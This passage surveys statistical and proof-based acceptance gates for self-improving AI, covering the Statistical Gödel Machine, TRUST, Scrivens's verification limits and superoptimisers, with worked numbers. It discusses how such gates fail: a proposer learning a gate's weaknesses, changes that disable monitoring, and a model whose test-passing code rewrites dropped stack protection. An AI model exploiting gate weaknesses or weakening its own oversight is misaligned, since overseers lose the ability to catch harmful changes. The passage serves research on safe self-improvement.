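Wu and colleagues prove that the system has at most a δ chance of ever accepting a candidate that is no improvement if two conditions hold. First, given everything that happened before test k, that test must have at most an α_k chance of accepting such a candidate. Second, the α_k must add up to at most δ.

The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances. The tests do not have to be independent, so the proposer can learn from earlier results. If the scoring method stays the same and the system changes only through accepted candidates, there is also at least a 1 − δ chance that its true score never falls.

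But the theorem does not guarantee any progress, and unlike the Gödel machine's target theorem, it does not account for what further searching might find. It also applies only to average scores, so an accepted change could still cause a rare disaster. If the score measures the wrong thing or the tasks change, the guarantee may not apply to the system's real work.

Wu and colleagues credit the statistics to Philip Thomas and colleagues, who introduced high-confidence policy improvement in 2015. Their method repeatedly updates a decision-making policy, and accepts a new policy only if past data show with high confidence that it will perform well enough.

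### How many evaluations a certificate needs

A certificate is useful only if the system can afford the evidence. For a simple test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded scores is likely to stray from its true value, Wu and colleagues show that it is enough to have

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

paired evaluations. Here μ is the true gain, α is the test's share of the error budget and β is the chance of missing the improvement. The test's power is 1 − β, the chance that it accepts an improvement of this size.

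Suppose a candidate solves 2% more tasks than the incumbent, and we want 80% power. At the first test, α is 0.025 and the formula gives

5,000 × (1.92 + 1.27)² ≈ 51,000.

At the tenth test, α is 0.05/110 and the number of evaluations needed rises to about 82,000. By the hundredth test it is about 113,000, so it grows slowly as the run continues. The size of the gain matters much more, since detecting a 4-point gain takes only a quarter as many evaluations as detecting a 2-point gain.

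The Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $6 per SWE-bench task. At that rate, running two versions on 51,000 tasks each would cost about $600,000, or 27 times the cost of the machine's whole SWE-bench run.

A better test can require considerably fewer evaluations. The Hoeffding test allows for the two versions differing on every task, which is unlikely after a small edit. If they differ on only 10% of tasks, an exact paired test needs, by a rough calculation, about 2,000 evaluations at the first test and 4,300 at the tenth. That is practical for many programs but still takes a lot of computation for a coding agent.

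### When confirmation helps and when it only adds cost

Wu and colleagues first tried their gate on a problem small enough that they knew the right answers. The system had to find the areas under 36 curves using Simpson's rule, which divides each curve into intervals. Each candidate changed the number of intervals to one of seven values between 8 and 64. The score was the share of the 36 areas that were accurate enough. The researchers did 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each to compare two rules. One accepted any candidate that did better on eight randomly drawn curves, and the other also required a confirmation test.

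| Allowed error | Gate | Runs with a false commitment | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | With confirmation | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | With confirmation | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |

With the larger allowed error, every run that made a false commitment had accepted a change that made the system strictly worse. Confirmation prevented this but required about 8.9 times as many evaluations, and it raised the final score by less than two points. The system without confirmation probably undid many of its bad changes later. With the smaller allowed error, screening made no mistakes, so confirmation only added evaluations.

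This experiment is good evidence for confirmation but not for a shared error budget. Testing every candidate at a flat 5% also led to no false commitments, and it needed slightly fewer evaluations.

A shared budget can make the gate miss real improvements. In a simulation where a candidate won 55% of comparisons and the test could use at most 512, a test at the 5% level accepted the candidate 28.7% of the time. At the stricter level left for the tenth test, the rate fell to 4.6%. This was partly because the test bet 20% of its money each time, which gains nothing in the long run unless the candidate wins slightly more than 55% of comparisons. But with at most 512 comparisons, no test at that level could have accepted this candidate more than 14.6% of the time.

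The researchers also simulated whole runs. In one setting with only weak improvements available, the system accepted an average of 1.30 real improvements per run at a flat 5%, and 0.32 with the shared budget. The shared budget cut the proportion of runs with a false commitment from 3.95% to 0.15%, but nearly all the false commitments it prevented would have made no difference to the score. This seems a poor trade unless a single bad change could do serious harm.

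### Two attempts at improving an image classifier

The revised 2026 paper also tests the full procedure on a neural network that sorts photographs into 100 classes of objects. The system trained copies of the current network with three different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. It selected the copy that did best on development images, then compared that copy with the current network on 25,000 images drawn at random from a separate pool.

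In the first attempt, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 of these images and the incumbent alone on 954, so the system committed the change. It then trained three copies of the new incumbent and selected one that was 0.43 points better on the development images. This time the candidate alone was right on 401 images and the incumbent alone on 405, so the system kept the incumbent.

On images that neither attempt had used, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.4% after the first change. The rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better than its parent, so the system lost almost nothing by rejecting it. Each confirmation took about half a minute of computation, compared with about four hours for all the training and development tests. The certificate needed little computation because classifying a photograph takes far less than training a network.

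The run shows that the steps work together, but two attempts are too few to show how often the gate makes mistakes. The certificate applies only to the pool of images, not to photographs in general. The first version of the paper, from 2025, reported accepted changes on several other learning tasks. Wu and colleagues no longer count those changes as certified, because the recorded bounds do not support accepting them.

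### Limiting the share of bad changes

A system that makes many reversible changes may be able to tolerate a few bad ones. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) describe TRUST, a gate that limits the expected share of bad changes among those the system accepts. They call this share the false evolution rate.

TRUST counts a change as bad only if it lowers the true score by at least a chosen tolerance, which was 10 points in the experiments. The test therefore only has to rule out a large loss, which takes much less evidence than proving a gain. But it can accept changes that lower the score by less than the tolerance.

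Small losses can add up, so that each version is acceptable compared with the last but the latest is much worse than the original. Jean Feng and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 for updates to medical software, where it is known as bio-creep. Wu and colleagues also credit them with noticing that useful updates become harder to approve as an error budget is used up.

TRUST slows this decline by making later tests easier after each acceptance. Let B be the error budget that remains, ρ the fraction of it offered to the next test, and R the number of changes accepted so far. The level of the next test, up to a fixed maximum, is

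α = ρ × B × (R + 1),

and the test uses up α / (R + 1) of the budget. With a budget of 30% for 30 rounds and equal shares, the first test has a level of 1%. After four acceptances the level is 5%, because one more bad change would now make up a smaller share of the total.

A language model can raise or lower ρ after reading the proposed edit and the results of earlier tests. The guarantee holds even if the model chooses ρ badly, because TRUST fixes the level before validating the candidate and never uses more than the remaining budget. The researchers tried TRUST without this guidance in only one setting, where the final score was 43.8% instead of 44.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

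TRUST also reuses validation tasks, so it requires stronger results on tasks it has used before. Gao and colleagues assume the size of this correction and give no way to estimate it from data. In their setting, they assume that a candidate that is truly 10 points worse will still look at least 8 points worse, on average, on reused tasks. If the proposer has adapted to those tasks more than this, the guarantee fails.

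### What TRUST achieved

The experiments used two language models on three benchmarks, two of them about answering questions from text and one about programming. The system could edit its prompts, memory and methods of working. Each gate had 30 rounds and 200 validation examples, and the researchers repeated every run with five random seeds. They judged the accepted changes on 300 separate examples. These are the averages over the six combinations of model and benchmark:

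| Gate | Accepted changes that were no improvement | Largest drop in score during a run | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever scores higher | 45.59% | 4.96 points | 23.6 points |
| Limit the error for each candidate | 1.11% | 0.01 points | 22.4 points |
| Limit the chance of any error in the run | 0% | 0 points | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 0.05 points | 24.8 points |

The second gate comes from *PACE*, and the third is a Hoeffding version of the Statistical Gödel Machine. The third gate accepted only three changes across its 30 runs. This is unsurprising, because certifying a small gain with that test can take tens of thousands of validation examples, and there were only 200.

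TRUST had the highest average gain, but it was only 1.2 points ahead of the simpler rule of keeping whichever version scored higher, and the simpler rule did better in two of the six combinations. TRUST accepted only about 11% to 21% of the real improvements it tested, compared with 38% to 60% for the simpler rule. A system can apparently make many bad changes and still gain about as much overall if it also accepts more good ones. TRUST's clearest benefit was stability. In one combination, the simpler rule fell an average of 8.5 points from an earlier peak, while TRUST's worst average drop was 0.27 points.

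The fall from 45.59% to 2.78% is an experimental result, and the theorem does not guarantee it. These figures count every accepted change that brought no improvement, whereas the theorem covers only losses of at least 10 points and limits their average share of accepted changes to 30%.

### Which error to limit

Suppose a system accepts 40 changes, two of which are bad. That 5% share is well within TRUST's limit, but the run fails under the Statistical Gödel Machine's criterion because it contains a bad change. If no good candidates exist, the two criteria are the same, because accepting any change makes the share of bad ones 100%.

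The criteria lead to very different thresholds as a run continues. This table shows the winnings a betting test needs at each stage, assuming that TRUST accepts a change at every fifth test and its language model leaves the shares equal:

| Test number | 5% for each candidate | 5% for the whole run | TRUST, 30% budget over 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $40 | $100 |
| 5 | $20 | $600 | $100 |
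| 10 | $20 | $2,200 | $50 |
| 20 | $20 | $8,400 | $25 |

TRUST's winnings are also easier to earn, because it bets only that the candidate is not much worse.

Limiting the chance of accepting even one bad change makes sense when a single one could do lasting damage, for example by deleting important records. For prompt edits that people can easily undo, limiting the share of accepted changes that are bad is probably better because the system can keep improving. But that limit applies to the average over possible runs, so a 30% limit would allow a system in which every accepted change is bad in 30% of runs and none is bad in the others.

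### When a change affects the tasks that follow

An accepted change can alter the work the system later receives. If a coding agent gets faster, people may start giving it harder problems, and the old test results may no longer apply. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds a correction for such shifts to the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate. The resulting system, SEA, calculates a lower bound on the gain, then subtracts an allowance that grows with the difference between the two versions' scores. It accepts the candidate if the result is above a small negative tolerance.

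To set the allowance, the designer has to know how strongly changes to the system affect its future tasks. Sengupta does not prove that the combined method is safe. He also left this gate out of the live coding experiments because it took too long. With each of two strong language models, SEA solved four or five more of 52 SWE-bench tasks than a control version did, but these gains are not evidence that the gate works.

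### Finding out why improvement has stalled

A higher average can hide new failures on tasks that the system used to solve. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses gains on failed tasks separately from changes on successful ones. Its framework, known as Safe Harness after an earlier title of the paper, covers edits to the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model.

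Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and a candidate improves on those tasks enough to raise the overall score by 5 points. On the other 60%, the candidate's results differ from the agent's by 5 points on average. Even if all of these differences are losses, they lower the overall score by only 3 points, so the candidate is at least 2 points better. The paper's main rule accepts a candidate only if this kind of lower bound stays positive after allowing for measurement error.

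The rule assumes that every candidate loses as much on successful tasks as the gate permits. If tasks are pass or fail and the gate permits an average change of 5 points, the rule cannot accept any candidate, even one that loses nothing, once the agent passes about 95% of its tasks. A second rule measures each candidate's own losses and can accept changes beyond that point, but smaller remaining gains take more evaluations to confirm. In the worst case, halving the distance to a perfect score at least doubles the minimum number of evaluations.

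Cai and colleagues also show how to tell whether a stalled system has a weak proposer or a gate with too little evidence. They generated 288 candidates for a set of data-science programming problems, and the gate accepted two. In further tests, an estimated 26% to 39% of the candidates from each of three proposal methods met the target for improvement, although these estimates were very uncertain.

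One rejected candidate seemed to add 14.6 points through its gains on failed tasks, but with only 48 validation tasks, the lower bound on that contribution was 3.8 points, below the 5 that the gate required. Extra runs on other tasks later put the contribution at 5.5 points or more. For this system, more validation data would probably have helped more than a better proposer.

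## Risk and progress over many modifications

The oldest argument for requiring proof is that small risks build up over many changes. If each accepted change has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of surviving n changes is 0.999^n, which is about 37% for 1,000 changes and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000. Yudkowsky had such long series of changes in mind when he argued for machine-checked proofs in 2008 and again in his work with Herreshoff on successors.

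### Independent, permanent and equally likely errors

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that one gate in a hundred is faulty and lets through a disaster at 10% of changes, while the other 99 never do. The average risk at the first change is still 0.1%, but the chance of survival is now 99% over both 1,000 and 10,000 changes. Errors are correlated in much the same way when proofs share assumptions, and they can be when a test gate's mistakes all come from one blind spot in the benchmark.

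The calculation also assumes that nobody can undo a bad change. If monitoring catches 99% of bad changes in time to undo them, the risk per change falls to 0.001%, and the system has about a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 changes. But Wu and colleagues point out that restoring an earlier version doesn't recover the resources already spent or the opportunities missed. A change that disables the monitoring may also be impossible to undo.

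The risk per change can rise above 0.1% if the proposer learns the gate's weaknesses, or fall below it if the gate becomes stricter. If the risk at change n is 0.1%/n², the risks add up to about 0.16% over an endless run, so the system has at least a 99.8% chance of never having a disaster. If the risk is 0.1%/n, the total grows without limit, although it is still only 1.4% after a million changes.

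The Statistical Gödel Machine lowers the error probability it allows for each successive change fast enough to keep the total bounded. A system that relies on tests therefore doesn't have to fail eventually just because risk compounds, but its tests must keep getting stricter, and stricter tests also reject more good changes.

### What a stricter gate gives up

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep its total risk bounded and still accept good changes without limit. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe candidate at step n, and TPRₙ (for "true positive rate") the chance that it accepts a safe one. The two requirements are:

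- Bounded risk: δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
- Unlimited progress: TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

Scrivens calls the accepted changes improvements, but the definition only requires them to be safe.

Suppose the gate sees one score for each candidate. The scores of unsafe candidates follow a bell curve with an average of 0, those of safe candidates follow one with an average of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best the gate can do is to accept every candidate above some threshold. Raising the threshold has this effect:

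| Unsafe candidates accepted | Safe candidates accepted |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0087% |

Scrivens uses a standard inequality to describe this trade-off:

TPR ≤ C × δ^β.

C and β depend on how much the safe and unsafe candidates overlap, and β is less than 1. In this example, C = 2.72 and β = 2/3 are valid choices. If the gate shrinks its error rate as δₙ = 1%/n², the expected number of safe candidates it accepts over an endless run is at most

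2.72 × 0.01^(2/3) × (1 + 1/2^(4/3) + 1/3^(4/3) + …) ≈ 0.45.

So the gate would accept less than one change on average, even if every candidate were safe. Scrivens proves that the total is finite for any schedule that shrinks at least as fast as c/n^p, with p > 1, provided the overlap meets certain conditions.

Scrivens acknowledges that this is not a general impossibility result. Some schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n), shrink more slowly and still have a finite total. With a schedule like this, the best possible gate can sometimes meet both requirements.

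A second theorem covers all schedules but only finite runs. If a run has N steps and a total error budget of B, the gate does best when each step gets an equal share. For a million steps and a budget of 1, each share is one in a million, and the gate accepts 0.0087% of safe candidates, or at most about 87 in the whole run. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a verifier assumed to accept half of all safe candidates and no unsafe ones.

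The ceiling rises very slowly with the length of the run, from about 33 for 10,000 steps to 87 for a million. The ceiling of 87 also depends on a generous budget of 1, which would give a system that saw only unsafe candidates a 63% chance of accepting at least one of them over a million steps. With a budget of 0.05, the ceiling falls to about 8. Scrivens accepts that a test gate may be good enough for runs of 100 steps or fewer.

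### A gate that measures distance

Scrivens's verifier starts from one version of the system known to be safe and accepts any candidate close enough to it. A companion paper by Scrivens (2026), *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, applies this to a simulated robot steered by a neural network with 240 parameters. On 100 test journeys, the robot never came closer to an obstacle than 0.326 units, which is the safety margin, m.

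The verifier also needs a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how far the robot's path can move for each unit of change in the parameters. Here L was 44.57, so the safe distance was

r = m/L = 0.326/44.57 ≈ 0.0073.

If a candidate's parameters are less than 0.0073 from the original ones, its path moves by less than 0.326 units and cannot reach an obstacle on any of those journeys. The gate only has to calculate one distance, which takes about 0.01 milliseconds, while running the robot takes 410 milliseconds.

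This check establishes safety but not improvement. The gate accepts a slightly worse controller near the original and rejects a much better one further away. It can keep accepting candidates forever, but they all lie within the same small distance of the original. The figure of 500,000 is therefore a count of safe variations on one program, not of successive improvements to it.

The guarantee also depends on L. Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 147,456 added trainable weights. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. Scrivens estimated L by trying 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five as a precaution. The estimate is reasonable but unproven, because the value in an untested direction could exceed it.

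The GPT-2 result rests mostly on testing, because the estimate played little part in setting the safe distance. The formula m/L gives about 97, but Scrivens capped the distance at 2.53, which was half the size of the original vector of added weights and the farthest distance sampled. All 50 changes tested within that distance were safe. If those 50 were a random sample, almost 6% of such changes could still be unsafe, at the 95% confidence level.

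For robot controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, the companion paper also calculates bounds on L that it describes as provable. Using these bounds instead of the estimates of L makes the safe distance much smaller. For one controller with 240 parameters, it falls from 0.0262 to 0.0021. For the largest controller, it falls from 0.0238 to 0.00003, so the allowed changes are only about 1/800 as large.

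### The information each gate receives

Scrivens concludes that safety gates should use verification instead of classifying candidates by their measured features. But the inequality applies to any rule that accepts some candidates and rejects others, including "accept everything within 0.0073". The theorem's conclusion doesn't hold for the verifier because the theorem assumes that unsafe candidates can turn up wherever safe ones do. If L is correct, there are no unsafe candidates within the safe distance, so that assumption is false for a gate that can measure the distance.

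A test gate given the same distance could use the same rule and do just as well, so the contrast is mainly between gates with different information. The verifier has a safe starting point, its margin and a limit on how quickly behaviour can change, while the classifiers in the theorem have only features on which safe and unsafe candidates overlap. Proof can be a good way to get the extra information, but the theorem doesn't show that it is the only way.

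More testing can also provide it. Suppose the overlap in the earlier example comes from random noise, and the gate can average several independent scores for each candidate. Keeping the same error budget of 1, the ceiling for a million steps rises quickly:

| Scores per candidate | Most safe candidates accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 4 | 2,900 |
| 9 | 40,000 |
| 16 | 226,000 |
| 25 | 597,000 |

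With 25 scores per candidate, the test gate does better than the assumed verifier. But repeating the test doesn't help if a candidate misbehaves only in situations that the benchmark never includes, because it will score well every time. A proof that covers those situations could then be much more useful than running the benchmark another thousand times.

### The companion experiments

Scrivens tried 18 classifiers as gates for the robot controller, and none met both requirements. One fixed neural network accepted 37% of unsafe candidates and 42% of safe ones over 500 steps, so it barely distinguished between them. Another, which Scrivens retrained on new data, rejected every candidate after step 42. A deeper network classified all its training examples correctly but then accepted many unsafe candidates.

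These results are weaker evidence for the theorem than they seem, because a gate with a constant error rate, however low, can't have bounded risk over an endless run. On artificial data with a wider gap between safe and unsafe candidates, for example, the best classifier accepted 86% of the safe ones and 18.5% of the unsafe ones, and it failed because its error rate stayed the same. Most of the experiments show that ordinary classifiers make mistakes, but they don't show how much a gate could achieve by becoming stricter in the best possible way.

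The verifier also had an easier task. It accepted all 500 candidates without an error, but the random parameter changes it was tested on were only about a thirtieth as large as those used to test the classifiers. When Scrivens tested it on changes as large as the classifiers', it accepted none.

To move beyond its current safe distance, the system can switch to the best version it has accepted, check that version's safety again and measure a new safe distance from there. Scrivens calls this ball chaining. Ten rounds of it improved the robot controller's score by about 10%. But in the run reported in detail, better routes passed closer to the obstacles, so the safety margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050, and the safe distance shrank with it.

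A simulated robot arm had the same difficulty when Scrivens added obstacles. Its reward stopped rising after about six rounds, when the margin was nearly gone. In one of the five runs, the gate accepted 6 unsafe candidates in 400 checks, so using an estimated constant did not always prevent errors. In a version without obstacles, "safe" meant only that the reward stayed above a threshold. Improving the reward then increased the margin, so the system could take larger steps over time.

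Scrivens also used chaining while training a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, of which about 1.3 million could change. The distance check accepted 158 of the 200 training steps without testing the model. For the other 42, Scrivens tested the model on ten harmful prompts, and it passed every time. With 50 prompts instead of ten, the model failed 20 of 49 safety tests, and the final version did not count as safe by this stricter standard.

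Each new round of ball chaining needs a fresh safety check, which in these experiments was a test. The method therefore combines testing and proof, because a test establishes that one version is safe and a mathematical bound extends that result to its neighbours.

### Evidence that grows with the run

Wu and colleagues prove a related limit on repeated certification. Suppose the error budget for the whole run is δ. Suppose also that no result of any test is more than C times as likely for the actual candidate as for one that is no improvement. A test that accepts useless candidates with probability α can then accept good ones with probability at most C × α. Adding this up over all the tests gives

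expected number of accepted changes ≤ C × δ.

A system that ran forever would therefore accept only finitely many changes. If each test consists of ten comparisons that the candidate either wins or loses, C is at most 2^10, or 1,024. With a 5% budget, the expected number of accepted changes is at most 51, however long the system runs.

This also explains the exception to Scrivens's first theorem. When scores follow a bell curve, an extremely high score can be arbitrarily many times more likely for a safe candidate than for an unsafe one. No fixed C covers every score, so Wu and colleagues' limit doesn't apply.

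The limit matters little in practice for longer tests. With 512 comparisons per test, it allows about 7 × 10^152 accepted changes. Wu and colleagues say that the limit can't predict when a real system will stop improving. They also note that the limit doesn't apply if a system collects more evidence for later tests.

The evidence needed can grow quite slowly with the number of attempts. The simple Hoeffding test needs about 51,000 paired evaluations to certify a 2-point improvement at the first attempt and would need about 231,000 at the millionth, or 4.5 times as many. Testing can therefore keep total risk bounded while accepting an unlimited number of changes, if valid evidence remains available and there are still 2-point improvements to find.

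The second condition can't hold forever on a score that runs from 0 to 100%, because there is room for at most 50 improvements of 2 points. Later improvements must be smaller, and detecting a 0.2-point gain takes 100 times as many evaluations as detecting a 2-point one. For a long-running system, the growing number of evaluations is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the shrinking error budget.

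### When greater flexibility makes learning fail

A system that learns from data can also lose the ability to learn reliably by making itself more flexible. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) measures flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a set of rules can label in every possible way. For example, a learner that separates points on a line using polynomials of degree 9 has a VC dimension of 10. It can perfectly fit any labels on ten different points, even if the labels are random and tell it nothing about the next point.

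Their main theorem concerns all the prediction rules that a system could reach by modifying itself. The system can guarantee good learning from a fixed amount of data, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the VC dimension of this whole collection is finite. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because the versions together may still fit anything.

Proofs do not necessarily prevent this failure. In the paper's model, the system changes itself only after proving that the change immediately raises its utility. If the utility function rewards flexibility as well as a good fit to past data, the system can prove this for every change in an endless series and still lose its guarantee of learning. The Gödel machine's target theorem is stronger because it covers utility over the machine's whole lifetime, so a proof of it would have to account for the later failures.

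The theorem is about the worst possible data, so its practical importance is uncertain. Large neural networks can fit random labels and still make good predictions on many real tasks. A system that exceeded the limit would lose a guarantee but might still learn well.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a test gate that preserves the guarantee. It sets a limit on flexibility before the system sees the validation data, and it accepts a change only if the new version stays within the limit and its measured error falls by more than

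2ε + τ.

ε is the largest measurement error to expect for any rule within the limit, and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. With high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ.

The risk of a wrong acceptance doesn't grow as the system makes more changes, because a single bound covers every rule it might try. The system can reuse the same validation data for all its changes. But each change must bring a large improvement. If the limit on the VC dimension is 100 and there are 10,000 validation examples, ε is roughly 10 percentage points, ignoring constant factors, so a change must reduce the measured error by more than 20 points. With a million examples, the requirement falls to about 2 points.

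This gate can accept only a limited number of changes. If the initial error is 40%, the lowest error possible within the limit on flexibility is 10%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the system can accept at most 30 changes. The guarantee also requires that the system cannot weaken the gate or raise that limit.

### Small mistakes about the distant future

A self-modifying agent can also get worse even if none of its mistakes looks serious at the time. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier shown that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself, as long as it judges future versions by its current goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect.

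Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and values later rewards less. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is less than 1, so the most it can expect is 1/(1 − γ). Its choices are at most ε worse than the best available, measured at the start. By step t, its later versions can be worse than the original by up to

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

Suppose γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01. The most the agent can ever expect is 100, and the possible loss starts at 0.01. It grows to about 0.03 after 100 steps, 1.5 after 500, and 100 after about 917, when the agent may achieve nothing from then on. At the start, the agent gives this little weight because a loss of 100 so far in the future is discounted to 0.01.

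Other imperfections do not grow this way. If the agent always makes the best choice according to its own beliefs and goals, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 2 out of 100, whether or not it can modify itself. Such an agent has no reason to adopt a version it considers worse. Tětek and colleagues find the same for small errors in the agent's model of the world and in its discount factor.

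These worst-case results assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way and that nobody corrects it, so they don't predict that a typical agent would decline this fast. But they do show that it can be dangerous for a gate to allow small losses. With γ at 0.99, a gate that allows a loss of 0.01 could accept a rewrite that works perfectly for 917 steps and then never earns another reward.

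## Proof as a constraint on a wider search

A system can require a proof for every change it installs without restricting how it searches for changes. It can run thousands of unproved candidates in a sandbox, build new ones from those that score well, and require a proof only for the candidate it selects to install.

This is a constrained optimisation problem, much like designing the lightest bridge that can carry ten tonnes. Let Q be the set of candidates that the proposer generates, U(q) the utility of candidate q, and φ the property that needs a proof, such as "never writes outside its own folder". With a proof budget of B for each candidate, the system has to

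maximise U(q) over all q in Q for which it finds a proof of φ(q) within B.

The loss is the gap between the highest utility in Q and the highest utility among the proved candidates. Suppose the best candidate in Q has a utility of 10 but breaches φ. The best candidate that meets φ has a utility of 8, but the system finds no proof for it and installs a proved candidate with a utility of 7. The total loss is 3. Two points come from the safety condition and would be lost even if the system could tell perfectly which candidates meet φ. The other point comes from requiring a proof.

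A larger B can only add to the proved candidates, although the system could have used the extra time to generate more candidates. A weaker φ also reduces the loss, because anyone who has proved a strong property can usually derive a weaker one in a step or two. But weak properties can still take a lot of work to prove. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports using 1,595 sessions with an AI agent over 70 days to prove that part of a decompression program never misuses memory. The proof does not cover whether the program decompresses files correctly.

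The loss also depends on how well the proposer writes candidates it can prove. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, kept the checker fixed and varied the proposer. The task was to lower a number in a proof about Grothendieck's constant, a constant from mathematical analysis, and each lower value needed its own proof. A language model making independent attempts lowered the number by a factor of 14. With feedback from the checker, the factor was 250, and a system of agents with planning and tools reached 400,000. Each figure comes from a single run. The agents started with an existing proof that people had divided into lemmas, which the agents could tighten one at a time. Without this starting proof, even the full system made no progress.

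### How much search power the constraint costs

Suppose the gains from 10,000 candidates follow a bell curve centered on zero, and whether a candidate has a proof is unrelated to how good it is. The best of the 10,000 is about 3.85 standard deviations above zero. If the system can prove φ for only 1% of them, it chooses from 100 candidates, and the gain from the best of those is about 2.51 standard deviations, or about 35% less.

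| Share of candidates with a proof | Gain from the best proved candidate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.85 | 0% |
| 10% | 3.24 | 16% |
| 1% | 2.51 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 1.54 | 60% |

A gate that rejects 99% of candidates therefore keeps almost two thirds of the gain. To recover the rest, the system would have to generate a million candidates instead of 10,000.

The loss is larger if most candidates are harmful, as random edits to a working program usually are. If the average candidate is two standard deviations worse than the incumbent, the best of all 10,000 candidates gains 1.85 standard deviations and the best of the 100 with proofs gains 0.51, a loss of 72%. The loss is larger still if a few changes are far better than the rest. If gains twice as large are only four times as rare, the best of 10,000 is typically about ten times as good as the best of 100, so requiring a proof loses about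 90% of the gain.

The best candidates may also be the hardest to prove. Suppose each extra standard deviation of gain halves the chance of a proof, while 1% of all candidates are still proved. The gains of the proved candidates again follow a bell curve, but its centre moves down by ln 2, or about 0.69. The best proved candidate then gains about 2.51 − 0.69 = 1.82, a loss of 53%. If each extra standard deviation instead cuts the chance of a proof to a quarter, the loss rises to 71%.

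Better candidates can also be easier to prove. If each standard deviation doubles the chance of a proof, the best proved candidate gains about 3.20, and the loss is only 17%. This might happen with sorting routines, where a clean design can be both fast and easy to reason about. For tools that help a coding agent, the opposite seems more likely.

### Why a proof is a poor guide for the search

A missing proof doesn't show whether a candidate lacks the required property, or how far it is from having it. By contrast, an engineer can calculate whether a bridge design carries ten tonnes and, if it doesn't, the shortfall, which shows roughly how much steel to add. The set of allowed candidates also depends on the prover, so a candidate rejected this year can be accepted next year with a better prover.

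A system that guided its search only with proofs would therefore learn little from its failures. Programs that make other programs faster have dealt with this problem for years by using tests to guide the search and proofs only to check the results.

### Superoptimisers

An ordinary compiler improves code by applying a list of known transformations. A superoptimiser searches for the fastest program that does the same job, including programs that no listed transformation would produce. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, a superoptimiser that treats correctness as a constraint and speed as the goal.

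STOKE repeatedly makes a random change to a short piece of machine code, such as replacing one instruction or swapping two. It runs the new version on test inputs, 32 by default, and counts how many bits of the output are wrong. It then combines this count with an estimate of the version's running time to get a score, where lower is better. STOKE always keeps a change that lowers the score and sometimes keeps one that raises it, so that the search doesn't get stuck. It uses a theorem prover to check whether a version matches the original on all inputs only after that version passes every test.

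The prover could handle fewer than 100 comparisons a second, while STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests a second. With 32 tests per candidate, testing was about 150 times as fast as proving. The tests also gave partial credit, so STOKE could distinguish nearly correct programs from badly wrong ones.

For a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL encryption library, STOKE found a program 1.6 times as fast as the output of gcc, a standard compiler, at its highest optimisation setting. The program was also slightly faster than the version experts had written by hand, and the prover confirmed it was correct. According to Schkufza and colleagues, no series of small changes that preserve behaviour leads from the compiler's code to this program. STOKE found it by starting from random instructions and ignoring speed until it had a correct program. A system that required a proof for every small step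 would not have found it, which is good evidence for requiring proof only at the end.

However, STOKE could handle only code without loops. In a program that went through a linked list, it could improve only the inside of the loop, and the result was slower than gcc's code. Partial credit could also mislead the search. When a number is rounded up to the next power of two, the answer contains a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns 0 gets all but one bit right. STOKE never found a correct program for this task from a random start. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) later trained the part of STOKE that chooses which changes to try, which improves the proposed changes without lowering the standard for accepting them.

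Language models can work on much longer programs, but a prover may be unable to check them. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to speed up machine code that averaged 130 lines and included loops. Existing tools could not prove that the rewritten programs were equivalent to the originals, so the researchers relied on about nine tests per program. After training, 95.0% of the model's programs passed, up from 61.4%, and the average speed-up over gcc rose from 1.10 to 1.46 times, counting programs that failed as no speed-up. Taking the fastest program that passed from eight attempts gave a speed-up of 1.93 times.

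The tests missed at least one kind of damage. When another model, Claude Opus 4, rewrote programs, roughly a quarter of those that passed all their tests had lost their stack protection, a check that stops a program when a bug has overwritten part of its memory. Removing the check makes a program faster and changes nothing else unless such a bug occurs. A proof of equivalence could also miss the removal if it compared only the outputs of normal runs. A gate would need to require separately that the protection stay in place.

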